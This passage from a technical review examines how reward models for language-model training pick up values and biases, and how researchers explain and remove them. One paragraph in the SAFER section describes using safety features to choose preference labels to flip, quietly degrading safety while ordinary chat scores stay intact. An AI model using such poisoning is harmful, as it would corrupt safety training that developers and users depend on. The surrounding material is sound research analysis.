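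Christian, Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that asking annotators which answer is worse, instead of which is better, might produce reward models that are more sensitive to harm. Psychologists have found that people attend more to good features when choosing an option and more to bad ones when rejecting it. The suggestion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers changed the question in the prompt and not the question put to annotators.

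They also observe that the best answers found for the "worst thing" question generally score lower than the best answers for the positive questions, and suggest that the reward model may give negative sentiment lower scores even where the question calls for it. The comparison can't support this, because scores for different prompts have no common zero point.

### Freedom and love

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" in the two small models was a hint that the base model influences a reward model's values. In the 2025 data, sharing a base model explained just over a quarter of the variation in how closely two reward models' rankings agreed. But models with similar rankings also tended to place similarly on RewardBench. After the researchers accounted for RewardBench placement, developer and size, the evidence for a separate effect of the base model was borderline.

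Christian and colleagues tested the same ten models more systematically in 2026. They wrote 54 versions of the prompt, varying phrases such as "best", "most good", "ever" and "of all time". Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. To measure values, they used a dictionary psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of human concern. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

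When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. The reversal rules out some simpler explanations. If Llama-based models gave agency words higher scores whatever the question, perhaps because those words appeared more often in Llama's training data, the difference would have kept the same direction.

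The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If two bell curves of equal width are 0.4 standard deviations apart, a random draw from the upper curve is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. So the difference is consistent, but the two groups overlap heavily.

The same pattern appears among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, but by a smaller margin, averaging 3.67 to 2.33. In the 2025 lists for the "greatest thing" question, a form of "love" ranked first in four of the six, and "freedom" in only one.

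The researchers also tried a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models gave higher scores to words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words for care, loyalty and sanctity. On the negative prompts, the difference clearly reversed only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, it kept the same direction, so it may reflect a general tendency to score those words highly rather than a moral preference.

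Comparing ten existing reward models can't show that the base model is responsible for any of these patterns, because the models differ in other ways too. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. The models also come from several developers, who used different data and methods.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

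Christian and colleagues next looked for the same difference in the language models' own word probabilities. They gave the 54 prompts to a small Llama model and a small Gemma model and ranked 82 nouns from the dictionary by probability. Llama ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive prompts and Gemma ranked communion words higher, while the pattern reversed for the negative prompts. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests, and the earlier pretrained versions, which have only learned to predict text, so it existed before instruction tuning.

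A second analysis covered every token the two vocabularies share, so it did not depend on the dictionary. It used the algebra behind DPO to express the difference between the two language models as a reward. If a token has probability p under Gemma and q under Llama, the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is proportional to ln q − ln p, plus a constant.

In practice, this simple difference gives absurd results. Suppose Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The difference in logarithms is 6.9, although neither model would ever write the token. "Freedom" at 5% under Gemma and 40% under Llama would get only 2.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the difference by the word's average probability:

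score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.47 and the meaningless token scores almost zero. As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, the formula ranked all ten words at the top.

The formula gave "Freedom" the highest score among about 85,500 shared tokens when applied to the small instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models. "Love" had the second-lowest score, just above a symbol for bold text. The researchers repeated the comparison for every pairing of a Llama 3 model with up to 70 billion parameters and a Gemma 2 model. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models. These results show that the contrast isn't limited to two small models, but they aren't independent, because the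 pairings reuse the same ten language models, and they all come from the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

### The same preference data on different base models

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama (about 3 billion parameters) and Gemma (about 2 billion), and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings. In one experiment, each model went through about 77,000 Skywork pairs twice. The other experiments used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection.

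The researchers saved the Skywork-trained models every 1,000 steps and repeated the exhaustive token search on each saved version. The gap between the two reward models was widest early in training. After that, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model did the opposite, raising "families" and lowering "accuracy". The gap narrowed over the first four saved versions but never closed, and the rankings of both sets of words settled about a third of the way through training.

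In the Unified Feedback experiments, training on more preference pairs brought the models closer together. Christian and colleagues estimate that reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The choice between the two collections of pairs had little effect.

That figure does not apply to every base model. When the researchers added a third, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, its reward model favoured communion words even more strongly than Gemma's did. The gap between Qwen and the other two did not close even with 106,000 pairs. On the Skywork data, it did not narrow during training and may have widened.

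The effect of the amount of data is also less certain than it looks, because every model went through its data twice, so those with more pairs also received more updates. In the Skywork experiment, each step used 16 pairs, so the rankings settled after about 50,000 pairs, during the first pass through the data. The remaining 27,000 or so new pairs did little to bring the two models together. The researchers also kept the random seed fixed, so they can't say how much the final gap would vary with other seeds. The choice of seed mattered a good deal in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

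Christian and colleagues saved computing power by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. This may help preserve the base model's values. Training all the weights might remove more of the difference.

Christian and colleagues also examined the two small models from the same developer, which had trained on more than 630,000 pairs and still showed a striking gap. This is weak evidence that large amounts of data fail to remove inherited values, because the developer had deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text during training. They acknowledge that this could have preserved its biases too.

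Even with these limits, the experiment isolates the base model's effect much better than the comparison of existing reward models. The preference pairs were identical, so annotators' opinions can't explain why one reward model was closer to "freedom" and the other closer to "love". The studies of political lean didn't compare different base models trained on the same preference pairs. But the experiment doesn't identify what in Llama's or Gemma's earlier training produced the difference, and agency and communion are not political positions.

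### Are one-word answers a fair test?

A reward model may never have been trained on a preference pair with a one-word answer, so its scores for single words could be as arbitrary as those for the unfinished sentences about walking the dog. One-word answers are appropriate here because the prompts specify one word, but they may still be rare in the training data.

Arbitrary scores would not produce the consistent pattern that Christian and colleagues found across 54 prompts, or its reversal when the question changed. The more serious problem is that one-word answers could exaggerate the base model's influence. If the preference pairs contain little information about how to score a single word, the reward model has to rely on whatever the base model already associated with it. The inherited difference might be much smaller on longer answers, which the preference pairs do cover.

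The 2025 study also tested answers longer than one token. Christian, Kirk and colleagues could not try them all, so they adapted a method for generating jailbreaks. It starts from a string such as "x x x" and repeatedly swaps in tokens, using the network's gradients to choose ones likely to raise the score. The highest-scoring three-token answer to the "greatest thing" question was "LIFE" with some formatting symbols, and the highest-scoring two-token answers included "LOVE". When allowed more tokens, the search found a string of near-English about "authentic Love" that ended with "Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68. Strings of programming terms scored as low as −16.97.

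These searches are weak evidence that results for single words carry over to longer text, though Christian and colleagues cite them as preliminary evidence for it. The searches used only the small Gemma-based model, so they can't show whether Llama-based and Gemma-based models still differ on longer answers. Most of the winning strings are also ungrammatical, which makes them less like real answers than the single word "love" is. A better test would be to write two versions of ordinary advice, one emphasising independence and the other relationships, and compare their scores from reward models with different base models.

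The argument that any of this affects chatbots depends on the top-ten lists, because training moves a policy towards the answers that score highest. Suppose a policy starts by answering "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 40%, and λ is 0.1. If the reward model scores "love" just 0.1 points higher, the share of "love" rises to 80% at the optimum. If it scores "freedom" 0.1 points higher, the share of "love" falls to 36%. The KL penalty doesn't correct such a bias, because it keeps the policy close to a starting point that has inherited values from the base model.

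Neither study trained a policy. The nearest evidence is in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, where Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to track how language models trade values off against each other during reinforcement learning. They found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had persistent effects compared with the choice of feedback data or training method. In their experiments, though, the base model was the policy's own starting point. To measure what a reward model passes on to a policy, researchers would have to train the same policy twice, once against a Llama-based reward model and once against a Gemma-based one, with both reward models trained on the same preference pairs.

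## Explaining a score: regressions, labelled parts and internal features

Exhaustive token search finds the words a reward model scores highest, and counterfactual pairs measure the effect of a feature that someone already suspects. Neither gives the full reasons behind a particular score. Suppose two answers to the same question both score 1.3. One is correct but curt, and the other is wrong but polite. The reward model may have reached the two scores like this:

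| | Correct and curt | Wrong and polite |
|---|---|---|
| Points for content | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Points for manner | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Score | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Or the model may have given no weight to manner and failed to penalise the mistake, scoring both answers 1.3 for content. Under the first explanation, the model needs to put less weight on politeness, and under the second, it needs to judge facts better. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, but they can be tested by removing the politeness from the wrong answer and scoring it again. Its score should fall to −0.2 under the first explanation and stay at 1.3 under the second.

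Fitting the existing scores is an easier test of an explanation than predicting how they will change when someone alters the answer, the training data or the reward model itself. Researchers have tried to explain scores with regressions, named sub-scores, internal features and written judgements, and have put some of these explanations to harder tests than others.

### A regression on 19 features

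In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used regression to study two versions of a small open reward model with 435 million parameters. OpenAssistant trained one version on three datasets, including WebGPT, and the other on those three plus Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. GPT-4 Turbo marked 19 features as present or absent in each text in Anthropic's 160,800 pairs. Two were "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which a reward model is supposed to learn from the data. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features, which it might learn by accident.

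The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

score = constant for the pair + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + …

Each β, called a feature imprint, estimates how many points its feature adds when the other features in the equation stay the same. The constant absorbs whatever the two answers in a pair have in common, including the arbitrary amount a reward model can add to every score for a prompt.

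The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the version without Anthropic's data and 2.09 in the version with it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a harmless answer would have a 30% chance of being preferred to an otherwise identical harmful one in the first version and an 89% chance in the second. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 without Anthropic's data and 0.81 with it, so an eloquent answer's chance of being preferred to a plainer one would fall from 80% to 69%.

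These estimates depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and Revel and colleagues found that a different language model assigned some labels differently. In 73% of pairs, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness gave no reason to prefer either answer. Since the constant removes whatever the two answers share, the imprints of those two features are estimated from the remaining 27%. A regression also can't separate eloquence from an unlisted feature that often occurs with it, just as the length bands couldn't separate length from detail.

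The researchers tested the regression's results more strictly by having a small language model change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs, about 1,600, while keeping the meaning. If eloquence raises scores, making a rejected answer more eloquent should sometimes lift it above the chosen one. However, only sentiment, not eloquence, had a statistically significant effect on the reward model's choices. The odds of a new disagreement with the human label rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

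The eloquence imprint remains a correlation, and the one attempt to manipulate eloquence did not confirm it. That attempt doesn't refute the imprint either, because 1,600 pairs may be too few to detect a modest effect, and the test counted changed choices rather than changes in score.

Revel and colleagues also tried to measure how training changed each pair of scores. They treated the scores of the chosen and rejected answers as coordinates and calculated the angle between the positions before and after training. That angle depends on the scores' arbitrary zero point. For example, if the scores are 2 and 1 before training and 1 and 2 afterwards, the angle is about 37 degrees. Adding 10 to both of the later scores doesn't change the reward model's preference, but it reduces the angle to about 21 degrees. The imprints don't depend on the zero point, so they are the better guide to what the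 reward model learned.

### What "alignment resistance" measures

The best-known figure from SEAL is an "alignment resistance" of 26%, the share of all pairs in Anthropic's dataset for which the reward model scored the rejected answer above the chosen one even after training on that dataset. The definition and detailed results cover the whole dataset, although the abstract could be read as applying the 26% only to pairs where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with people.

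| Reward model's choices before and after adding Anthropic's data | Share of all pairs | How often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label both times | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only afterwards | 26% | 74% |
| Matched only before | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched | 18% | 34% |

The last two rows add up to the 26%. The identical figure in the second row is a coincidence. The agreement rates cover only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred one of the answers.

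"Resistance" is what most people would call training error. A reward model that matched every label would also have learned the labellers' mistakes, and Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of the pairs they checked. GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with most of the labels that the reward model never matched, which suggests that many of those labels were doubtful. It could also mean that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share a bias, such as favouring eloquent answers. Revel and colleagues read many of the pairs and often could not tell the two answers apart, which supports the view that the labels were doubtful.

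### Adding up 19 named scores

A regression describes a reward model's behaviour without using its internals. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces ArmoRM, a reward model whose score is a sum of named parts.

The researchers started with eight datasets in which each answer has its own ratings, for instance from 1 to 5 for truthfulness. Turning such ratings into preference pairs discards information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. They then froze an ordinary reward model based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, replaced its single output with 19, and fitted each output to one kind of rating.

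A second, much smaller network reads only the prompt and decides how much each part should count:

score = sum over the parts of (weight for this prompt × adjusted part)

The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. In a simplified version with two parts, safety and helpfulness, a request for help with a crime might get weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A refusal rated 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness would score 0.69, while a compliant answer rated 0.1 and 0.8 would score 0.31. For a maths question, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9. A refusal with the same ratings would then score 0.27, and a safe, useful answer rated 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.81.

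The parts need adjusting because most of them were highly correlated with verbosity, which is itself one of the 19. Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity part from each of the others:

adjusted part = part − λ × verbosity part

Each part has its own λ here, unrelated to the KL penalty. The researchers chose each λ so that the adjusted part is uncorrelated with the verbosity part across UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers. This resembles ODIN's approach to length and has the same weakness, because the adjusted part may still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

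ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from and 89.3 for one with 340 billion parameters. Splitting the score into parts therefore didn't reduce accuracy, although ArmoRM also had extra training labels.

The model's accuracy doesn't show that its parts are labelled correctly. Wang and colleagues trained the weights on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, which is lower when the weighted parts better predict people's choices. If the part called "honesty" measured confidence, and people liked confident answers, including it would still help the model predict their choices.

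### Do the names fit?

The model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, gives a reason for doubt. Its example is a request for synonyms of "beautiful", answered with a short list of words. These are the three largest coefficients in the resulting score, after the adjustment for verbosity:

| Part | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
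| Following instructions | 0.079 |

Neither the question nor the answer contains code. The part is called "code complexity" after the ratings it learned to predict, and the name may well be accurate for programs. But the part has to extrapolate to score a list of adjectives, and the name doesn't describe what it measures there.

A large coefficient doesn't prove that the part affected the result. If the code part gives every list of synonyms the same value, it adds the same amount to each list's score and doesn't change their ranking. To explain why one answer beat another, a developer would have to multiply each coefficient by the difference between the two answers' values for that part. This is also a single example, which Wang and colleagues included to demonstrate the software.

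The documentation also compares five of the parts with human ratings of the same answer. ArmoRM predicted about 2.8 for helpfulness (people gave 3), 2.9 for correctness (3), 3.5 for coherence (4), 1.4 for complexity (2) and 1.3 for verbosity (2). All five predictions were too low, but coherence was highest and complexity and verbosity were lowest in both sets.

A part could predict ratings well without measuring the quality it is named after, because good qualities tend to occur together. A part that measured overall quality could predict helpfulness, correctness and coherence quite well. A stricter test would use pairs of answers that people rated very differently on one quality and about the same on the rest. The part named after that quality should pick the higher-rated answer, and do so more reliably than the other parts. If the "safety" part were the best guide to which answer was more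 helpful, its name would be misleading, even if ArmoRM did well on RewardBench.

Some parts would explain little even if they passed. Two of the 19 are an overall score and an overall quality rating, so a high value on either only means that the answer was judged good. No part measures politeness, so if the frozen network favours polite answers, that preference has to enter the score through parts with other names. In the opening example, ArmoRM might give the wrong answer a high value for "helpfulness", and a developer could not see that politeness was responsible.

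*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, compared ArmoRM with a Skywork model that has a single output. It estimated the gap between two answers' scores at each layer and recorded where the gap first reached half its final size. In the Skywork model, that point came about 90% of the way through the network, whatever kind of quality distinguished the answers. In ArmoRM, it came earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. *reward-lens* attributes the difference to ArmoRM's many parts and prompt-dependent weights, which is plausible, but the two models also had different training data. Knowing where in the network a preference forms also doesn't show what the preference is based on.

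### Building the score from internal features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that each of ArmoRM's parts is itself an unexplained number, and that separate ratings for each quality are expensive to collect. Their design, SARM, needs only ordinary preference pairs.

SARM uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activations with a few active features out of many, in the hope that a person can interpret each one. The researchers trained theirs on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, using 50 million sequences of general text. They used only the activations from the last token of each sentence because they wanted features that reflect the sentence's meaning, not just the current word. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the autoencoder has 65,536 features and allows 192 to be active at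 once.

They then built the reward model in these steps:

1. Keep the first half of Llama's layers and discard the rest.
2. Attach the part of the autoencoder that turns activations into features, and freeze it.
3. Add a final layer that gives each feature one weight.
4. Train the final layer and the remaining Llama layers on about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

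The score is read at the last token of the answer:

score = activation₁ × weight₁ + activation₂ × weight₂ + …

Inactive features contribute nothing, so every score is an exact sum of at most 192 terms. The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a full-sized Skywork model and 66.5 for ArmoRM. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the result fell to 68.4, so training the autoencoder improved accuracy.

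It's less clear that the features stayed readable. The autoencoder learned its features from the original Llama, but training on preference pairs then changed the layers that feed into it. Freezing the autoencoder fixes how it computes each feature from those layers' output, but the output itself still changes. The Bradley–Terry loss rewards only correct choices, so it would not discourage the lower layers from activating a "programming" feature for tidy prose if that improved those choices.

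### How to misread a feature

The sum is exact, but the names given to the features can be wrong. To name them, Zhang and colleagues ran the finished reward model on RM-Bench, collected texts that activated each feature and had GPT-4o describe what the texts had in common.

GPT-4o described feature 58353 as technical and analytical content, such as calculations and programming. Its weight is positive, so it raises the score. The researchers print three texts that activated it. Two are the last lines of maths solutions, each with a final answer in a box, and the third sums up the advantages of a way of writing code. All three could come from the end of a finished solution, so a feature that detects completeness would also have activated on them.

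A bonus for technical content does little harm when both answers to a maths question are technical, but a bonus for sounding finished would give a wrong answer with a confident boxed result an advantage over a careful, unfinished one. A developer could test which reading is right with two more texts, a calculation that breaks off halfway and a complete answer to a gardening question. Only the calculation should activate the feature if it detects technical content, and only the gardening answer should if it detects completeness.

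The description of feature 60427 is even more doubtful. GPT-4o linked the feature to ethics, privacy and respectful communication, but one of the three printed texts is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," a stock closing line with no ethical content. If the feature responds to polite endings, the wrong but polite answer could earn points for politeness that would be labelled as ethics.

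Three texts are too few to establish what either feature detects, and the short printed samples may not be typical. But GPT-4o also based its descriptions on texts that activated the features, which doesn't test whether the descriptions hold up on texts that should leave the features inactive.

Zhang and colleagues tested the feature that best distinguished chosen from rejected answers in RM-Bench's safety pairs. They multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the chosen answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for all other answers.

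Part of this result follows from the design, since changing a feature's weight can only affect answers in which the feature is active. But the feature was active mainly in good answers to safety prompts, in a benchmark that the researchers had not used to choose it, and this supports a link with safety. A feature that detected the wording of refusals could produce much the same result, however, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. Scoring needless refusals of harmless requests would help to show whether the feature responds to safety or only to the wording of refusals.

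### Testing safety features on the training data

SARM explains only its own scores, so a developer can't use it to find out why an existing reward model gave an answer 1.3. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished reward model. They used reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

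To find the features related to safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the chosen answers and over all the rejected ones, then calculated

contrast = (chosen total − rejected total) / (chosen total + rejected total + C)

where C is the average combined total across all features. It keeps rare features from ranking high by luck. With C at 500, a feature with totals of 900 and 100 has a contrast of 0.53. One with totals of 9 and 1 has the same ratio but a contrast of only 0.02.

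GPT-4o then read texts that activated the features with the largest contrasts, positive or negative, and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the 32 features that received a 5. To check GPT-4o's judgement, they had people rate 500 random features, and more than 80% of these ratings matched GPT-4o's. But the people and GPT-4o read the same texts, so a coincidence in those texts could mislead both.

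The contrast of the top-ranked feature is hard to interpret. GPT-4o described the feature as detecting content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Shi and colleagues give its contrast as 0.59. By their formula, a positive number means that the feature was more active in the chosen answers, which should be the safer ones. They may have printed the size of the contrast without its sign. If the sign is right, the feature might respond to any discussion of harmful material, including a refusal that explains why the request is harmful. GPT-4o would then have identified the topic correctly but been wrong to limit the feature to content that engages in or promotes such material.

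Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features as a group by altering the training data. They measured how strongly each answer activated the safe features relative to the unsafe ones, then gave each preference pair a safety score based on how much higher this measure was for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. In one experiment, they swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and in another, they removed the lowest-scoring pairs. They trained new reward models on the altered data and compared them with models trained on data where they had chosen which pairs to alter at random or by the gap between the two answers' original reward scores.

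Before any changes, the two reward models scored 92.3 and 94.9 on RewardBench's safety prompts and about 89 on its chat prompts. Shi and colleagues report that swapping a small number of labels sharply reduced the safety score but barely affected the chat score, and that removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved safety.

The result is evidence that the 32 features relate to safety, because otherwise swapping the pairs selected with them would have done no more damage than swapping random pairs. The small effect on chat is weaker evidence, because all the preference pairs came from safety datasets, and corrupting them was always likely to harm safety most. The experiment also doesn't show that each feature's description is correct. Several of the 32 could be misnamed, and the group could still be used to select pairs with a clear difference in safety.

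Someone who can change a few labels in a preference dataset could also use the features for sabotage, by choosing the labels whose change would most damage safety while barely affecting ordinary chat scores. A developer who checked only chat quality might not notice.

### Switching off formatting features

Sun and colleagues tested six reward models on RM-Bench and confirmed that formatting still misled the models. Their method, SteerRM, switches off features that respond to formatting. It needs no retraining and no descriptions from GPT-4o.

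A language model wrote 500 answers with Markdown formatting and then removed only the formatting marks, giving 500 counterfactual pairs. The researchers ran both versions through a reward model and used publicly available sparse autoencoders to turn the activations into features. They ranked the features by

average rise in activation with formatting / variability of the rise

after putting both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature with an average rise of 0.5 and a variability of 0.1 gets a 5, while one with a larger rise of 0.8 but a variability of 0.4 gets only a 2. The ranking therefore favours features that respond to formatting every time over those that respond strongly to some texts. The top ten became the features to remove.

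Most of the leading candidates were in the second to fourth of the network's 32 layers. This makes sense for formatting, which consists of marks such as asterisks and number signs that a network can detect before it processes a sentence's meaning. Similar features appeared in different reward models built on Llama 3.1.

When the reward model scores a new answer, SteerRM converts the activations into features, sets the ten features to zero, and converts the result back into activations for the rest of the network. The six reward models originally had accuracies between 33.9% and 53.7% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. SteerRM raised these accuracies by an average of 7.3 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy. Sun and colleagues also report encouraging results for a Gemma-based reward model and for another style bias.

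This is the most direct test of an internal explanation among these methods. If these ten features carry a preference for formatting, removing them should help when formatting favours the wrong answer, and it did. Overall accuracy did not drop, which suggests that the features carried little information about correctness.

But the gain was modest. A reward model that started at 33.9% and improved by the average amount would reach 41.2%, still worse than guessing. Some of the remaining errors may come from length, because the elaborate answers in RM-Bench are also much longer than the concise ones. Others may come from formatting information in features outside the top ten.

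Converting activations into features and back also changes the scores, even before any feature is removed. The autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations and don't reproduce the reward model's perfectly. In the first ten layers, the ones Sun and colleagues considered usable, the conversion alone moved scores by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. A gap of 1 point corresponds to a 73% preference, so this is a sizeable error. It does less harm if both answers in a pair move by the same amount, but part of any change in accuracy could come from the conversion rather than from removing features.

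The errors grew by orders of magnitude in deeper layers, so the method is best suited to biases that a network detects early. Flattery is probably harder to isolate, since recognising it requires understanding what the user believes and whether the answer endorses it.

### Reward models that write their reasons

A generative reward model writes a judgement before it gives a verdict or a grade. For the two answers in the opening example, it might write that the first is correct but abrupt and the second is friendly but gets a date wrong, then choose the first. Anyone can read this, and a developer can check whether the date is wrong.

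A written judgement can describe an answer accurately without giving the real reason for the verdict. The model may have chosen the second answer for its politeness and then given a more acceptable reason. One test is to edit the written judgement and then have the model produce its verdict from the edited text. If changing "gets a date wrong" to "is accurate throughout" never alters the choice, the choice didn't depend on that claim.

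A model that passes this test may still be biased, because a bias can shape the written reasons themselves. For example, a model that favours bullet points might check plain text more strictly for mistakes. To detect this, a researcher could have the model judge counterfactual pairs, in which two responses have the same content but only one uses bullet points. If the model always prefers the bulleted version and says it is more accurate, that explanation must be false.

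The style and sycophancy tests in earlier sections suggest that using a language model as the judge doesn't remove these biases. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments, language-model judges chose the sycophantic answer more often than people or scalar reward models did. In reWordBench, text-generating reward models lost accuracy when the wording changed, as scalar ones did.

Those experiments compared verdicts, so they can't show how much any written reasons determined the choice. They also used models from 2025 or earlier. On RewardBench 2, language-model judges from that period were about as accurate as the best scalar models. Zhang and colleagues list scores of 72.3 for GPT-4.1, 71.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 67.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model and 73.6 for SARM.

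## Removing a bias: ties, reweighting and substitution

Length balancing, ODIN's separate head and SteerRM each correct a bias that a developer has already identified. A more general repair requires explaining how preference training comes to rely on a spurious feature. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) explains this for a simplified model and derives a repair that changes only the training data.

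### How a spurious feature gets into the score

Their model describes each answer by a fixed list of features. Some determine how good the answer is, and the rest are spurious, meaning that changing them alone would never change which answer people prefer. The score is a weighted sum of all the features, and training adjusts only the weights.

Take one feature of each kind, quality and length. For every preference pair, let q be the chosen answer's quality minus the rejected answer's, and let s be the same difference in length, both in arbitrary units. If the gaps between scores stay well below 1, the Bradley–Terry curve is close to a straight line. With unlimited data, the best-fitting weights then solve two equations:

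average(q²) × quality weight + average(q × s) × length weight = 2 × average(q)

average(q × s) × quality weight + average(s²) × length weight = 2 × average(s)

Length can enter the score in two ways. Chosen answers may be longer on average, which makes average(s) positive. Or differences in length may go along with differences in quality, which makes average(q × s) positive. Moya and colleagues call the first mean bias and the second correlation leakage. In these four examples, average(q) is 0.2, and average(q²) and average(s²) are both 1:

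| Average skew towards longer answers, average(s) | Link between length and quality, average(q × s) | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In the second row's dataset, better answers tend to be longer, so people who choose by quality should pick longer answers on average. They didn't, so the best fit gives length a negative weight. Balancing a dataset for length produces this situation because it removes the average skew but leaves the link between length and quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which cancels the average skew of a style by other means, acknowledges the same gap. This gap may be one reason policies trained on balanced data wrote shorter answers than their starting models in Singhal and colleagues' test on Stack and in Bu and colleagues' test on WebGPT.

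In the third row, length is both skewed and linked with quality, but it gets no weight, because the skew is exactly what the link with quality would produce. The same happens whenever annotators judge by quality alone and the average difference in length is proportional to the difference in quality. Moya and colleagues prove that spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, which allows this exception. But *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), a post about the same research, says that spurious features get a high weight whenever they correlate strongly with true value, which is a stronger claim than the algebra supports.

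Real reward models probably don't benefit much from the exception. A network learns only an imperfect estimate of quality, so length can still help it predict the choices that this estimate gets wrong.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not change the weights, because the equations already assume unlimited data. A length weight does no harm as long as length predicts quality as it did in training. In the first row, chosen answers lead by 0.10 points on average, but the lead would shrink to 0.06 if the skew towards longer answers reversed.

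Moya and colleagues analyse DPO, where the score is the policy's implicit reward. The same equations hold for a scalar reward model with fixed features, because DPO uses the same loss, and Thornley and colleagues say that in RLHF the analysis describes the reward model. The approximations are less suitable for reward models, because a model that assigns 95% probability to a choice has a score gap of about 3, far outside the straight part of the logistic curve, and because training changes the network's features as well as their weights. The theory also doesn't cover the later training of a policy, where even a small length weight can have a large effect.

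### Training on pairs of equal quality

Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features. A coin toss decides which answer counts as chosen, and the training loss function stays the same.

Suppose the two answers differ only in length, and the reward model scores the longer one 1 point higher. The loss is 0.31 if the longer answer wins the coin flip and 1.31 if the shorter one does, for an average of 0.81. With equal scores, the loss would be 0.69 either way. Training therefore pushes the gap towards zero, which it can do only by reducing the weight on length. The weight on quality doesn't affect the loss for this pair.

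The last row of the table covers a case where ties make up a quarter of the training data and the tied responses differ strongly in length, with an average(s²) of 5. The length weight falls from 0.27 to 0.08, and the quality weight rises from 0.27 to 0.36.

Moya and colleagues first confirmed the formulas on artificial data with linear models. They then trained a small neural network on data in which spurious features correlated with quality, and tested it on data where that correlation was reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once the training set had 32,000 pairs.

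The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Others, such as building age and lobby size, did not matter but had a correlation of 0.99 with true value in the training data. Some ties, called "informative", paired hotels that differed greatly in these irrelevant features, and others paired hotels that differed less.

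| Training data | Accuracy with the same correlation | With no correlation | With the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Less informative ties added | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Informative ties added | 92% | 83% | 87% |

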